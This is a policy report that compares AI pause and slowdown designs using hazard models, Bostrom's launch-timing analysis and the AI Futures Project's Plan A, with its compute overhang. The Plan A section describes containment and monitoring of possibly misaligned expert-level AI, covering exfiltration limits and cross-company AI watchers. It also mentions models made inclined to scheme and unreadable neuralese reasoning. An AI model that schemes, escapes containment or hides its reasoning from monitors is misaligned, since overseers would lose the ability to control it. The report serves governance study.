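Calero proposes a yearly cap on each company's research compute, with a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. Companies could earn a higher research cap with an approved safety case. Just below the cap, a progressive tax would slow growth further, to give society time to adapt. That tax conflicts with Koh and Sanguanmoo's best rule, which has no charge below the limit. Their rule is for a technology that may turn out to be good or bad, whereas Calero wants the tax to address social harms that increase smoothly with the speed of progress. A government would have to decide whether reducing those harms was worth the risk of deterring useful research.

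The LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* suggests slowing AI development so that the amount of progress seen in 2025 would take five to ten years. The slowdown would start as soon as possible, so nobody would have to decide when to pause. One reply pointed out that choosing the right rate is as hard as choosing the right date for a pause, and that a pause is simpler to enforce. Calero accepts that a pause could be better in some circumstances, such as when harm increases very abruptly with capability or when there are no good warning signs.

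Another commenter proposed a staircase, in which progress would stop at each level until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing models. A steady ramp, by contrast, might keep rising while understanding fell further behind. An adaptive speed limit can work like a staircase, since it stays flat whenever the regulator has learned nothing that would justify an increase. But if scientists need stronger models to understand the current ones, the first step could last indefinitely.

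### Why a constant restriction slows the wrong part

Many simple rules slow progress by roughly the same factor throughout. This helps explain why the constant compute share simulated by the AI Futures Project added most of its delay while AI capability was low. Suppose the first half of takeoff would take 12 months without a limit and the second half 6, because AI speeds up its own development. A rule that slows progress by a factor of three would add 24 months to the first half but only 12 to the second. To add 24 months to the second half, the government would have to slow it by a factor of five.

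The group values the later time more, partly because smarter AI systems can then do more of the work on alignment and governance. A government could get closer to this pattern by reducing the permitted share as models improved. Starting restrictions before the Automated Coder milestone mostly delays that milestone and does less to lengthen the takeoff period. Everyone in the group is confident that strong restrictions should be in place by roughly that milestone, but they disagree about whether to begin now. One argument for beginning early is that a government that plans to wait may change its mind or recognise the milestone only after AI has passed it.

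How much to slow the later part depends on how sharply the danger rises. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) assumes that, at full speed, danger grows exponentially with capability and three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range. A small advance at the top of the range would then be nine times as dangerous as an equal advance at the bottom. Nobody has measured the actual share.

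### The danger of lingering

Slow progress near dangerous capability also increases one part of the danger, the state hazard, which builds up each month that a model exists. Thieves have longer to steal its weights, and other developers have longer to catch up. Calero warns that time in a critical window could do more harm than good if people did not use it to prepare.

Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that someone steals a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. The total chance is about 22% over 12 months and about 52% over 36 months. If the developer cut the monthly chance to 0.5% after the first year, the 36-month total would be about 30%. Better security would remove most, but not all, of the extra risk from the two added years.

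The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if protections against theft and distillation are weak, it may be better to spend the extra time at lower capability, where competitors have less to copy. A constant share of compute would then have some advantage. The group also argues that US companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so if they race ahead, a rival could get the same capabilities almost immediately. If companies slowed down and improved their security quickly, the United States might have a larger lead when AI reached superhuman levels. On that view, the slow period should begin before a stolen model would be dangerous, and progress beyond that level should wait until companies can protect their models.

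## Weighing the risk of moving fast against the risk of waiting

A slower restart gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but it also adds to state hazard, the danger that builds up each month a model exists. Whether going slower is worthwhile depends partly on how much of the total danger is step hazard, the danger that comes with each move to a stronger model whose behaviour is still unknown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

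Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use state hazard to argue that slowing technology down usually makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the hazard per year, δ, depends only on the level of technology, A. If technology advances at speed v, the world spends 1/v years on each unit of progress, so

total hazard = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

If the hazard at any moment depends only on the level of technology, doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level and so halves the total hazard. Stopping forever at a level with any hazard would eventually lead to catastrophe. If the hazard comes instead from the steps between levels, with each new technology an experiment that has a fixed chance of disaster, there is still no reason to slow down, because running the same experiments later leaves the total unchanged.

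The argument depends on everything speeding up together, including protective measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which safety improves on its own timetable. Hazard in that example is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and grows as (1 + t)^k. Total hazard is finite if k is below 1, so civilisation may survive, but infinite if k is above 1, which makes a catastrophe certain. The case for slowing AI relies on something like this example, since the aim is to hold back capability while safety research continues.

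### A model with both hazards

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combines the two hazards with safety research in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the takeoff period that follows the Automated Coder milestone. A lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Four equations describe what happens:

compute: K(t) = K₀·e^(Gt)

capability: dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

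safety knowledge: dS/dt = σ·y(s)

hazard per month: λ = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Compute, K, doubles every six months regardless of how the lab uses it. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and its growth depends on x, the share of compute that goes to capability research. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The function φ rises tenfold over the period because stronger models are better at AI research.

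Safety knowledge, S, grows faster when the lab gives safety research a larger share of compute, s. At the usual share of 5%, each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so raising the share to 100% makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast.

In the hazard equation, h is the state hazard per month and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Knowledge shrinks both by the factor e^(−S). Adding up λ over the whole period gives the total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75% probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

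The inputs are judgments, not measurements. Gan took the 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk at full speed and the 40% risk under regulation from the AI Futures Project's example, then treated the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the risk that far. Gan chose the equal split between state and step hazard at full speed as an illustration. Many people would start from a much lower risk. The paper cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5% to 10%. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), also by Gan, applies the same account of hazard to agreements between countries.

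### Two restarts after the same pause

Suppose the lab stops advancing for 12 months at the start of takeoff. Its compute quadruples during that time, and it then has to decide how much of that compute to use for capability research.

It could retrace the path it would have followed without the pause, only later. If x₀ is its old research share, τ the length of the delay and u the time since the restart, then

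x₀·e^(−Gτ)·K(τ + u) = x₀·K(u)

The left side is the delayed lab's research compute, and the right side is what the lab would have used at the same stage without a pause. If the lab has four times as much compute in total, one eighth of it provides as much as one half did before. The longer the delay, the smaller the share the lab needs. The lab reaches every level of capability exactly a year late and at the old pace, and it can use the spare compute for safety research or customers. Gan calls the full policy learn-then-replay, because the lab also spends the whole pause on safety research.

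Alternatively, the lab could go back to spending half its compute on capability research and catch up. It then has four times the research compute it had at the same stage of the old path, so it starts out twice as fast. The advantage shrinks to about a third by the end, and takeoff finishes in month 23 instead of month 30.

The replay corresponds to a cap on research compute that restarts at its old level and rises at the old rate, so the fourfold gap never closes. Catching up happens if the government removes the cap at once.

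To isolate the effect of speed, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. The replay then has no benefit at all, because the lab follows the same path after a year of extra exposure. For the lab that catches up, the change in total hazard is

ΔH = δ·h(F\*) − ∫ h(F)·t₀′(F)·C/(e^(γt₀(F)) + C) dF

with the integral running from F\*, the level at which the lab paused, to 1. The product δ·h(F\*) is the hazard of keeping the current model for δ months. The integral is the state hazard that the lab avoids by passing through later levels more quickly. In it, t₀(F) is the date at which the lab would have reached level F without a pause, so t₀′(F) is the time it would have spent per unit of capability there. The fraction is the proportion of that time it saves. C measures the research capacity that the lab gave up by pausing, and γ is the rate at which research capacity grows. After a 12-month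 pause at the start, the saving is half the time at first and about a quarter by the end.

In Gan's scenario, waiting adds 0.028 to total hazard and catching up removes 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%, even though nobody has learned anything, because the lab spends more time at a fairly safe level and less at dangerous ones. The state hazard of the first model is about 0.002 a month and that of the last is about 0.6, so a year with the first adds less hazard than a few weeks with the last. If every level were equally dangerous, the pause would raise the risk, because takeoff would end five months later.

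The gain disappears if the pause comes too late. The state hazard of the model the lab has to keep running rises nearly tenfold by month 12.8, when the effects of waiting and catching up cancel out, at about 0.27 each. A 12-month pause that starts any later raises the risk, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

### How danger depends on speed

This result conflicts with the overhang argument because, in the hazard equation, step hazard per month is assumed to be proportional to speed. A given gain in capability therefore carries the same step hazard whether it takes a year or a week. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), also by Gan, slower research likewise adds state hazard without changing step hazard. Belrose, however, argued that people are worse at correcting mistakes when capability jumps.

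A short derivation, made for this report, shows what changes if hurrying carries an extra danger. Let step hazard per month be k·v^p, where v is the speed at which capability rises. Gan's assumption is the case p = 1. Gaining one unit of capability takes 1/v months, so the hazard for that unit is

R(v) = h/v + k·v^(p−1)

State hazard, h/v, always falls as speed rises. If p = 1, step hazard stays at k and the fastest speed is the safest. If p is above 1, step hazard rises with speed, and R is lowest where its derivative is zero:

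h/v² = (p − 1)·k·v^(p−2), which gives v^p = h/((p − 1)k)

Going faster reduces the total hazard below that speed and increases it above. The table uses invented values, h = 0.01 and k = 0.04, and sets normal speed to 1.

| Speed | State hazard | Total if p = 1 | Total if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.085 |

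If p = 2, half the normal speed is best, but a quarter of it is no better than normal. A ramp can therefore be too slow even when hurrying is dangerous.

The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) similarly finds that, for technology in general, the least risky growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage from the revision, quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), covers the case in which hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then increases the risk from new experiments, and the safest rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as any state hazard exists.

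Gan acknowledges that a faster catch-up could add risk in this case but does not calculate how much. A rough estimate using the paper's inputs keeps step hazard at its original value for the old pace and lets it rise with the square of speed. Catching up after a 12-month pause then adds about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the net saving of 0.17 calculated above, and the probability of catastrophe rises to about 78%. The added hazard equals the saving when p is about 1.6.

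A lab that replays the old path never exceeds the old pace, so its step hazard does not depend on p. The next table compares the two restarts, assuming nobody learns anything from the pause.

| | Replay the old path | Resume the old share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for capability research | 12.5% | 50% |
| Takeoff ends | Month 30 | Month 23 |
| Catastrophe risk if p = 1 | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Catastrophe risk if p = 2 | 75.7% | 77.7% |

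A cap that rises somewhat faster than the old trend would put a lab between these two columns. Such a cap would save some time at the dangerous levels without doubling the speed on the first day. Nobody has estimated p for AI, so the choice depends on how much weight to give Belrose's point about feedback.

### What safety research has to achieve

A gradual restart has another advantage if people use the time well. Gan compares what a month of safety research saves with what a month of waiting costs:

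value of an extra month = m·A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge that researchers gain in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. The formula assumes that the lab follows its old path afterwards. At the start of takeoff, the value is 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It turns negative around month 16, when the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard is left to prevent.

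When researchers learn from the pause, replaying the old path carries less risk than catching up, even if p = 1. At the productivity level Gan fitted, a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety work leaves a 15% risk if the lab replays the old path and a 20% risk if it catches up by resuming its old research share, though the pause in the second case starts six weeks later. The lab that catches up has done fewer months of safety research when it reaches the most dangerous models.

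A regulator would not know in advance how productive safety research would be. Gan asks how low that productivity could be while the regulator still kept two promises, that hazard never exceeds a ceiling and that no level of capability arrives more than a year late. The ceiling is 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The one-year limit is roughly the time a rival would need to catch up with a leader that stopped.

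Without any safety knowledge, the last model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes about 17. The lab has at most 30 months, made up of the 18 months of a normal takeoff and a year of delay. If research productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no policy can both meet the hazard ceiling and keep the delay within a year.

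Learn-then-replay can keep them at 69% if all the spare compute goes to safety research throughout. The risk of catastrophe is then 8% if research is less productive than the fitted value. At the fitted productivity, the risk is 2%, compared with 75% at full speed. The full-speed risk rises to 94% if research is half as productive as the fitted value.

The drawback is that customers get no service for 30 months. They lose all of the service's value over the first two years but only 13% over five years, because compute and model quality grow so much that most of the value comes later. If takeoff would normally last 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss is 43%.

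A company without customers would also have no revenue for 30 months, yet its compute keeps doubling in the model. In a milder version that is easier to imagine, the lab could spend 7.5 months on safety research alone if the regulator can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. It would then give 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. That policy reduces five-year service by 4% and two-year service by about half, and again leaves an 8% risk.

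These results depend heavily on whether lessons from early models apply to later ones. If half of safety knowledge becomes useless during takeoff, learn-then-replay can keep both promises only if research is slightly more productive than the fitted value. Researchers who align a system that can write software might learn little about aligning one that can deceive experts, which would make the approach much weaker.

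Slow progress in safety research affects some rules more than others. A ceiling on hazard makes the lab wait until its models are safe enough. If safety research is a quarter as productive as expected, the ceiling delays some levels of capability by 52 months. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with full speed, because the lab spends so long with dangerous models. Fixed compute shares, with 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety, still lower the risk by 15 points with only a year of delay. If safety research achieves nothing, those shares raise the risk by about 5 points. A ramp that waits for safety findings therefore needs a plan in case they never come, such as withdrawing the current models.

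### The case for a late, short pause

Gan's lab does best to stop at the start of takeoff, but there is also a case for waiting until the dangerous system exists. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes it as part of a broader argument about which launch date would give people alive today the longest expected lives. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. Safe superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400 years, while a failed launch would kill everyone. If x is the chance of failure, launching now is better than never launching when

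(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

The choice is less extreme if researchers can make a later launch safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces the chance of failure. Bostrom's solution amounts to launching as soon as the chance of failure has fallen to

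(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The next table applies this to an initial 50% chance of failure.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Delays are longest when progress is moderate, because too many people die waiting for a small improvement if progress is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

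Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they can study AGI itself, he expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years after AGI exists but before it is fully deployed. In some, it is also best to speed up the development of AGI. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

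He also adds safety tests to his model, so the best launch date depends on their results instead of being fixed in advance. The lab launches early if its system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. The tests he models can tell a terrible system from a passable one, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

Gan tested when a later pause would be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, the best time for a 12-month pause is still the start. If half of early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time moves to month 9.2. But pausing then lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for pausing at the start, so a government that paused too early would lose little.

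Much of the disagreement between Bostrom's and Gan's models comes from their assumptions about how dangerous a capable AI system is during a pause. Bostrom's model assumes that catastrophe happens at launch, so the only harm from delaying AGI is the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. Gan's model assumes that a system is dangerous for as long as it is running, so a pause near the end of takeoff means months with a very dangerous one. A late pause is therefore more attractive if developers can contain the system and prevent its theft. Bostrom accepts that systems close to AGI could make the world more dangerous even before full deployment, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and that this would favour a shorter pause.

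### Pauses that go wrong

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Regulation may produce paperwork without reducing the risk. Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into exempt military programmes. A temporary halt may turn into a permanent ban if each group of decision-makers finds a reason to wait a little longer.

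His list also includes the overhang. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can build dangerous systems on consumer hardware, where nobody can regulate them. A gradual restart addresses the sudden jump after a pause, but it wouldn't solve this problem because any compute cap would then be unenforceable.

The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are only a few months apart, so the pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but it could also continue after it was no longer needed. He thinks that allowing development once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that the standards would be hard to define precisely enough. An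 international prohibition has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

### Objections to Bostrom's premises

The argument for moving fast depends on whose interests count. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who has long written about AI risk, objects that Bostrom considers only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, a central concern of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom says that he is examining one perspective among several and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom replies that this lets Bostrom distance himself from reckless conclusions while still spreading them.

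Haggstrom also argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being when he should ask what they want. Haggstrom thinks few people would accept even a small chance of everyone's death in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

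Other readers have questioned the 1,400-year figure, which assumes that superintelligence would extend everyone's life and not just the lives of a powerful few. Medicine might also extend lives considerably without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom agrees that such a medical breakthrough could justify a longer delay, but he treats it as a variation on the main case and does not estimate how likely it is.

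Even modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the chance of failure starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level. Waiting 9.4 years would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today, with a 19% risk at launch. If they would accept a tenth less life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live later, they could wait about 19.6 years, and the risk would fall to 6%.

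These objections weaken the case for hurrying towards AGI more than the case for pausing once it exists. If researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system, a pause at that point is valuable however much weight people give to future generations.

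## Plan A: a proposed ten-year ramp and the compute it builds up

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A, is a year-by-year scenario in which the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The longest hold in its ramp comes after AI reaches human level but before it goes far beyond, roughly where Bostrom would put one. The AI Futures Project recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it. It published the scenario on 9 July 2026 and was still correcting it in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

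### From the deal to 2040

In the scenario, the US government concludes in the late 2020s that it cannot control AI development while racing China, and proposes a joint system of regulation. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). China agrees because its leaders share some of the same fears, and because it is losing the race and so an enforced tie suits it. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. The deal opens with a temporary halt to training, and the infrastructure for a restart is ready in 2030.

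In Plan A, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train new models under a capability ceiling in the early 2030s. The United States and China raise the ceiling together and at the same rate, aiming to go as fast as safety allows. People everywhere can use the resulting models.

The two countries stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. A LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes this as a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities from around 2035. The pause starts at the end of what this report calls the takeoff period. Very large numbers of these expert-level AIs then work on alignment and most other research for the rest of the decade.

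The systems may not be fully aligned at this stage, so the safety case rests mainly on containment. The data centres have so little outgoing bandwidth that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report suspicious behaviour to human monitors. The plan depends on containment keeping the state hazard of such capable systems low for about five years.

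Plan A's timetable would change if its assumptions about containment or alignment looked wrong. In the AI Futures Project's LessWrong discussion, a co-author wrote that if containment fails below top-expert level, the hold should come at whatever lower level containment does work, and that if alignment takes longer than expected, the hold should last longer.

Around 2040, once people are very confident that they have aligned AI systems, governments give those systems control over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons. Human governments continue to make everyday policy. In the scenario, an intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, in which AI systems improve AI and the improved systems do so even faster. Alexander says it comes so soon only for the sake of the story. If the aligned systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence would be safe, he would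 give them until 2100.

Even in the slow part of this plan, the economy would roughly double each year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. These projections come from *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group.

The scenario is less clear about how the two countries would settle a dispute over the ceiling. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the Consortium, the international body that runs the deal, has no procedure for resolving disagreements before one side resorts to destroying the other's data centres. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a Plan A co-author, gives a partial answer. If all countries can see each other's research and rules, their regulators can compare standards and negotiate until they match. This would help resolve disagreements about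 the facts, but would do little when governments accept different levels of risk.

### Why the authors reject both extremes

Plan A predicts that a fast restart would produce misaligned AI or severe social upheaval. It rejects a very long halt mainly because the agreement would probably not last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades before lapsing, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. One Plan A author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously degrading in its first ten years.

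If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.7% a year. A halt would then have a 12.5% chance of lasting 30 years and about a 3% chance of lasting 50. The risk might fall as countries became used to the agreement, or rise as its original supporters left office, but a plan that needs a halt to last 50 years looks fragile under most assumptions.

Alexander gives other reasons for finishing within a decade or two. A country that had hidden a small share of its chips might eventually build a dangerous system with them. Like Bostrom, he expects that dangerous training runs will eventually need so little hardware that nobody could enforce a limit. The world would also spend longer at risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers without advanced AI to help. He thinks this last reason alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the others, but still decades rather than centuries.

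*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* agrees with Calero that delay is most useful when researchers can study systems similar to the dangerous ones. A long slowdown before the transformer would have produced safety research that people mostly had to discard. The post adds that alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of research at human speed, so researchers need capable AI systems to do most of the work. It therefore argues that a well-managed five-year slowdown could reduce the risk much more than ten years spent at a low level of capability.

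The co-author roughly estimates that a ten-year Plan A, carried out well, would have a 95% chance of leading to a great future. A ten-year slowdown enforced by strict compute caps, with no exemption for safety research, would have a 50% chance, and no slowdown would have a 20% chance. These are one person's guesses about a plan they helped write. If they are roughly right, strict caps alone would provide less than half of the possible benefit, and the rest would come from how companies use the time.

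Some readers were more hopeful about a long halt. One thought the world might change as much over the next century as Europe has since 1926, becoming more peaceful and democratic, and would then be in a better position to develop AI. An author replied by citing the group's estimates of how soon agreements fail. The scenario includes a complete shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative. In another reply in the same discussion, the AI Futures Project accepted that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

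### How much compute accumulates

Under Plan A, the world's stock of AI compute grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2030 to 2033, and by 0.1 to 0.3 OOM a year from 2034 to 2040. These rates come from a supplement to the scenario, quoted in Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought. The early rate, about fivefold a year, matches the recent growth of frontier training runs and is well above the growth of AI chip sales. Plan A therefore restrains hardware mostly after 2033, when the stock at most doubles each year.

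By the start of 2033, three years of growth at 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year have increased the world's compute by 2.1 OOM, which Davidson rounds to a factor of 100. One more year at that rate and six years at 0.2 OOM a year add another 1.9 OOM. By the start of 2040, the world has about 10,000 times the compute it had in 2030.

Davidson's objection is that this compute would feed an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. An explosion driven by software needs no new chips, because AI systems find better algorithms and run them on the hardware that already exists. The more hardware they have, the faster they can go. The authors of Plan A themselves estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times as fast, so

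speed-up = 5^(orders of magnitude of added compute)

Two orders of magnitude give a factor of 5² = 25, and four give 5⁴ = 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. The next table applies these factors to an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030 compute.

| Deal collapses at the start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1× | 1 year |
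| 2033 | about 100× | 25× | 2 weeks |
| 2034 | about 600× | 90× | 4 days |
| 2040 | about 10,000× | 625× | 14 hours |

The figures in the last row vary widely with the later growth rate. At 0.1 OOM a year, the speed-up by 2040 would be about 240, and at 0.3, about 1,640. But most of the increase comes from the first four fast years. If compute grew by 0.3 OOM a year instead of 0.7 in those years, and by 0.2 afterwards, the total by 2040 would be 2.4 OOM. The speed-up would then be about 48, and the explosion would take a little over a week.

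If the deal has a constant 6.7% chance of failing each year, it has about a 19% chance of failing before 2033 and a 31% chance of failing between then and 2040. So by Plan A's estimates, if the deal fails in its first decade, there is about a three-in-five chance that it fails after compute has grown a hundredfold.

The factor of five comes from a model, and nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a tenfold increase in compute speeds research up only about 3.2 times, and the explosion in 2040 would take nearly four days. Some experiments and other steps also take a fixed amount of time, however many chips are available. If these made up 5% of the original year, the explosion would take at least 18 days. With the factor of five, it would last about 32 days in 2033 and 19 in 2040, so the second hundredfold increase in compute would shorten it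 much less than the first. Even 19 days is very little time for a government to notice the explosion, decide what to do and act.

How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Davidson notes that if the default path had a 99% chance of causing extinction, a much faster explosion could hardly make it worse. But if the risk was 10% and a shortage of compute would have prevented a software-driven explosion, Plan A would have supplied the missing compute. Its collapse could then leave the world in far more danger than if nobody had slowed down. People who are only moderately worried about AI therefore have more reason to fear the stored compute than those who expect disaster without the plan.

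Few organisations could attempt a rapid explosion in 2030, but more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and know-how through the 2030s. Each would also have reason to fear that another might go first.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that the added compute could easily lead to "more risk than if no slowdown had happened at all". It proposes letting each country destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapses, so its whole case for building up compute depends on that threat being credible.

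### The stock of forbidden algorithms

Under the plan's "total research transparency" policy, companies may research new algorithms but have to publish them, and the Consortium then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic essay, describes the policy as the main way the countries decide what to regulate, since open research lets outsiders judge the risks.

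The forbidden methods would also build up as an overhang. Under Plan A, anyone who broke the deal could look up every company's forbidden methods and apply them almost at once, whereas in an ordinary pause each company would know only its own unused methods. If the forbidden methods added up to 0.2 OOM a year, a small fraction of recent progress, ten years of them would be equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute, on top of the added hardware.

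The authors hope companies will have few discoveries to store up, because a company that has to share its discoveries with competitors has less reason to look for them. Readers doubted this, arguing that being first with a method would still be worth something and that many researchers like to publish. A podcast host reported in the LessWrong discussion that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, found the argument about publishing compelling and agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

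Another reader wrote a short story about how such regulation might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague account of a new technique that seems to make its model subtly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints, and by the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, other companies have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme, and a busy president has to persuade several other leaders to withdraw it. The reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way. The story illustrates a real difficulty with regulating algorithms, which are hard to define and easy to copy, and whose effects may become clear only after many companies depend on them.

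### Letting hardware grow or letting algorithms advance

Davidson proposes reversing the plan. Governments would stop hardware growth by banning new compute and chip factories, and would let algorithms improve slowly. Models could reach the same capability with far fewer chips in the world.

Suppose governments want effective compute to rise by 4 OOM over the decade. The table illustrates the trade-off by comparing three ways to get there. This simplified comparison was made for this report and uses the same fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in chips.

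| Source of the increase | Growth in chips | Speed-up from added chips if the deal collapses | Compute needed to match the best 2030 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 10,000× | 625× | Same as in 2030 |
| Half each | 100× | 25× | One hundredth |
| Algorithms only | None | None | One ten-thousandth |

A hardware-led ramp makes a collapse more dangerous, whereas a software-led ramp makes it easier to build a powerful model in secret. The table understates the danger of the software-led ramp because more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would probably still make an intelligence explosion faster than in 2030.

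Plan A's authors want most progress to come from compute, but they expect some algorithmic progress and think alignment research will inevitably produce some. The estimates in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, so Davidson's description of a pause in software progress is somewhat too strong.

#### Alignment

Adding hardware lets developers choose safer but less efficient methods, which is the best argument for it. Many current models reason in ordinary text, which people can read and monitor. Reasoning in streams of internal numbers, sometimes called neuralese, might be more efficient, but nobody can easily read it. With enough extra compute, developers could ban neuralese and still reach the same capability. Plan A calls this extra compute a safety tax and describes being able to spend compute this way as one of the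 main benefits of a slowdown.

Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage, but replies that people will eventually have to align systems that use neuralese anyway, unless they ban it forever. Under Plan A, a highly capable and readable AI would do that work. Under his alternative, a less capable AI would do it, but there would be much less stored compute around if something went wrong. The choice depends on whether having a more capable AI researcher is worth the added danger of a collapse, and he thinks neither he nor the authors know.

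#### Leaks

The authors' other main reason for preferring hardware is that algorithms leak more easily than chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates how much progress secret projects could use at three levels of secrecy. The sum is simple:

progress leaked = (share from algorithms × fraction of algorithms leaked) + (share from compute × fraction of model weights leaked)

With full publication, an estimated 67% of algorithmic progress and 10% of weights would leak. (The post labels the 67% as the fraction defended, but its totals work only if 67% is the fraction leaked.) Weighting the two equally gives about 38%. The table also applies this calculation to a ramp in which all progress comes from algorithms.

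| Secrecy | Leaked if half of progress is algorithmic | Leaked if all of it is | Safety-relevant information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 38% | 67% | 90% |
| Selected auditors report in redacted form | 24% | 47% | 40% |
| Almost no outside communication | 7% | 14% | 0% |

At each level of secrecy, the software-led ramp leaks about twice as much as Plan A. Under the strictest secrecy, it would leak less than Plan A with full publication, but the public would know almost nothing about whether the models were safe. A government that chose slow algorithmic progress would probably have to give up much of the openness that Plan A relies on for good regulation.

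Davidson suggests that companies could reduce the leaks by improving their security, designing software that runs badly on other people's hardware, and favouring algorithms that help only at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses some evidence for the last idea, from experiments comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. In a training run of about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer's advantage was equivalent to having about six times as much compute. At 10^17 FLOP, it was equivalent to 28 times as much. A secret project with few chips would therefore gain much less from stealing an algorithm like that.

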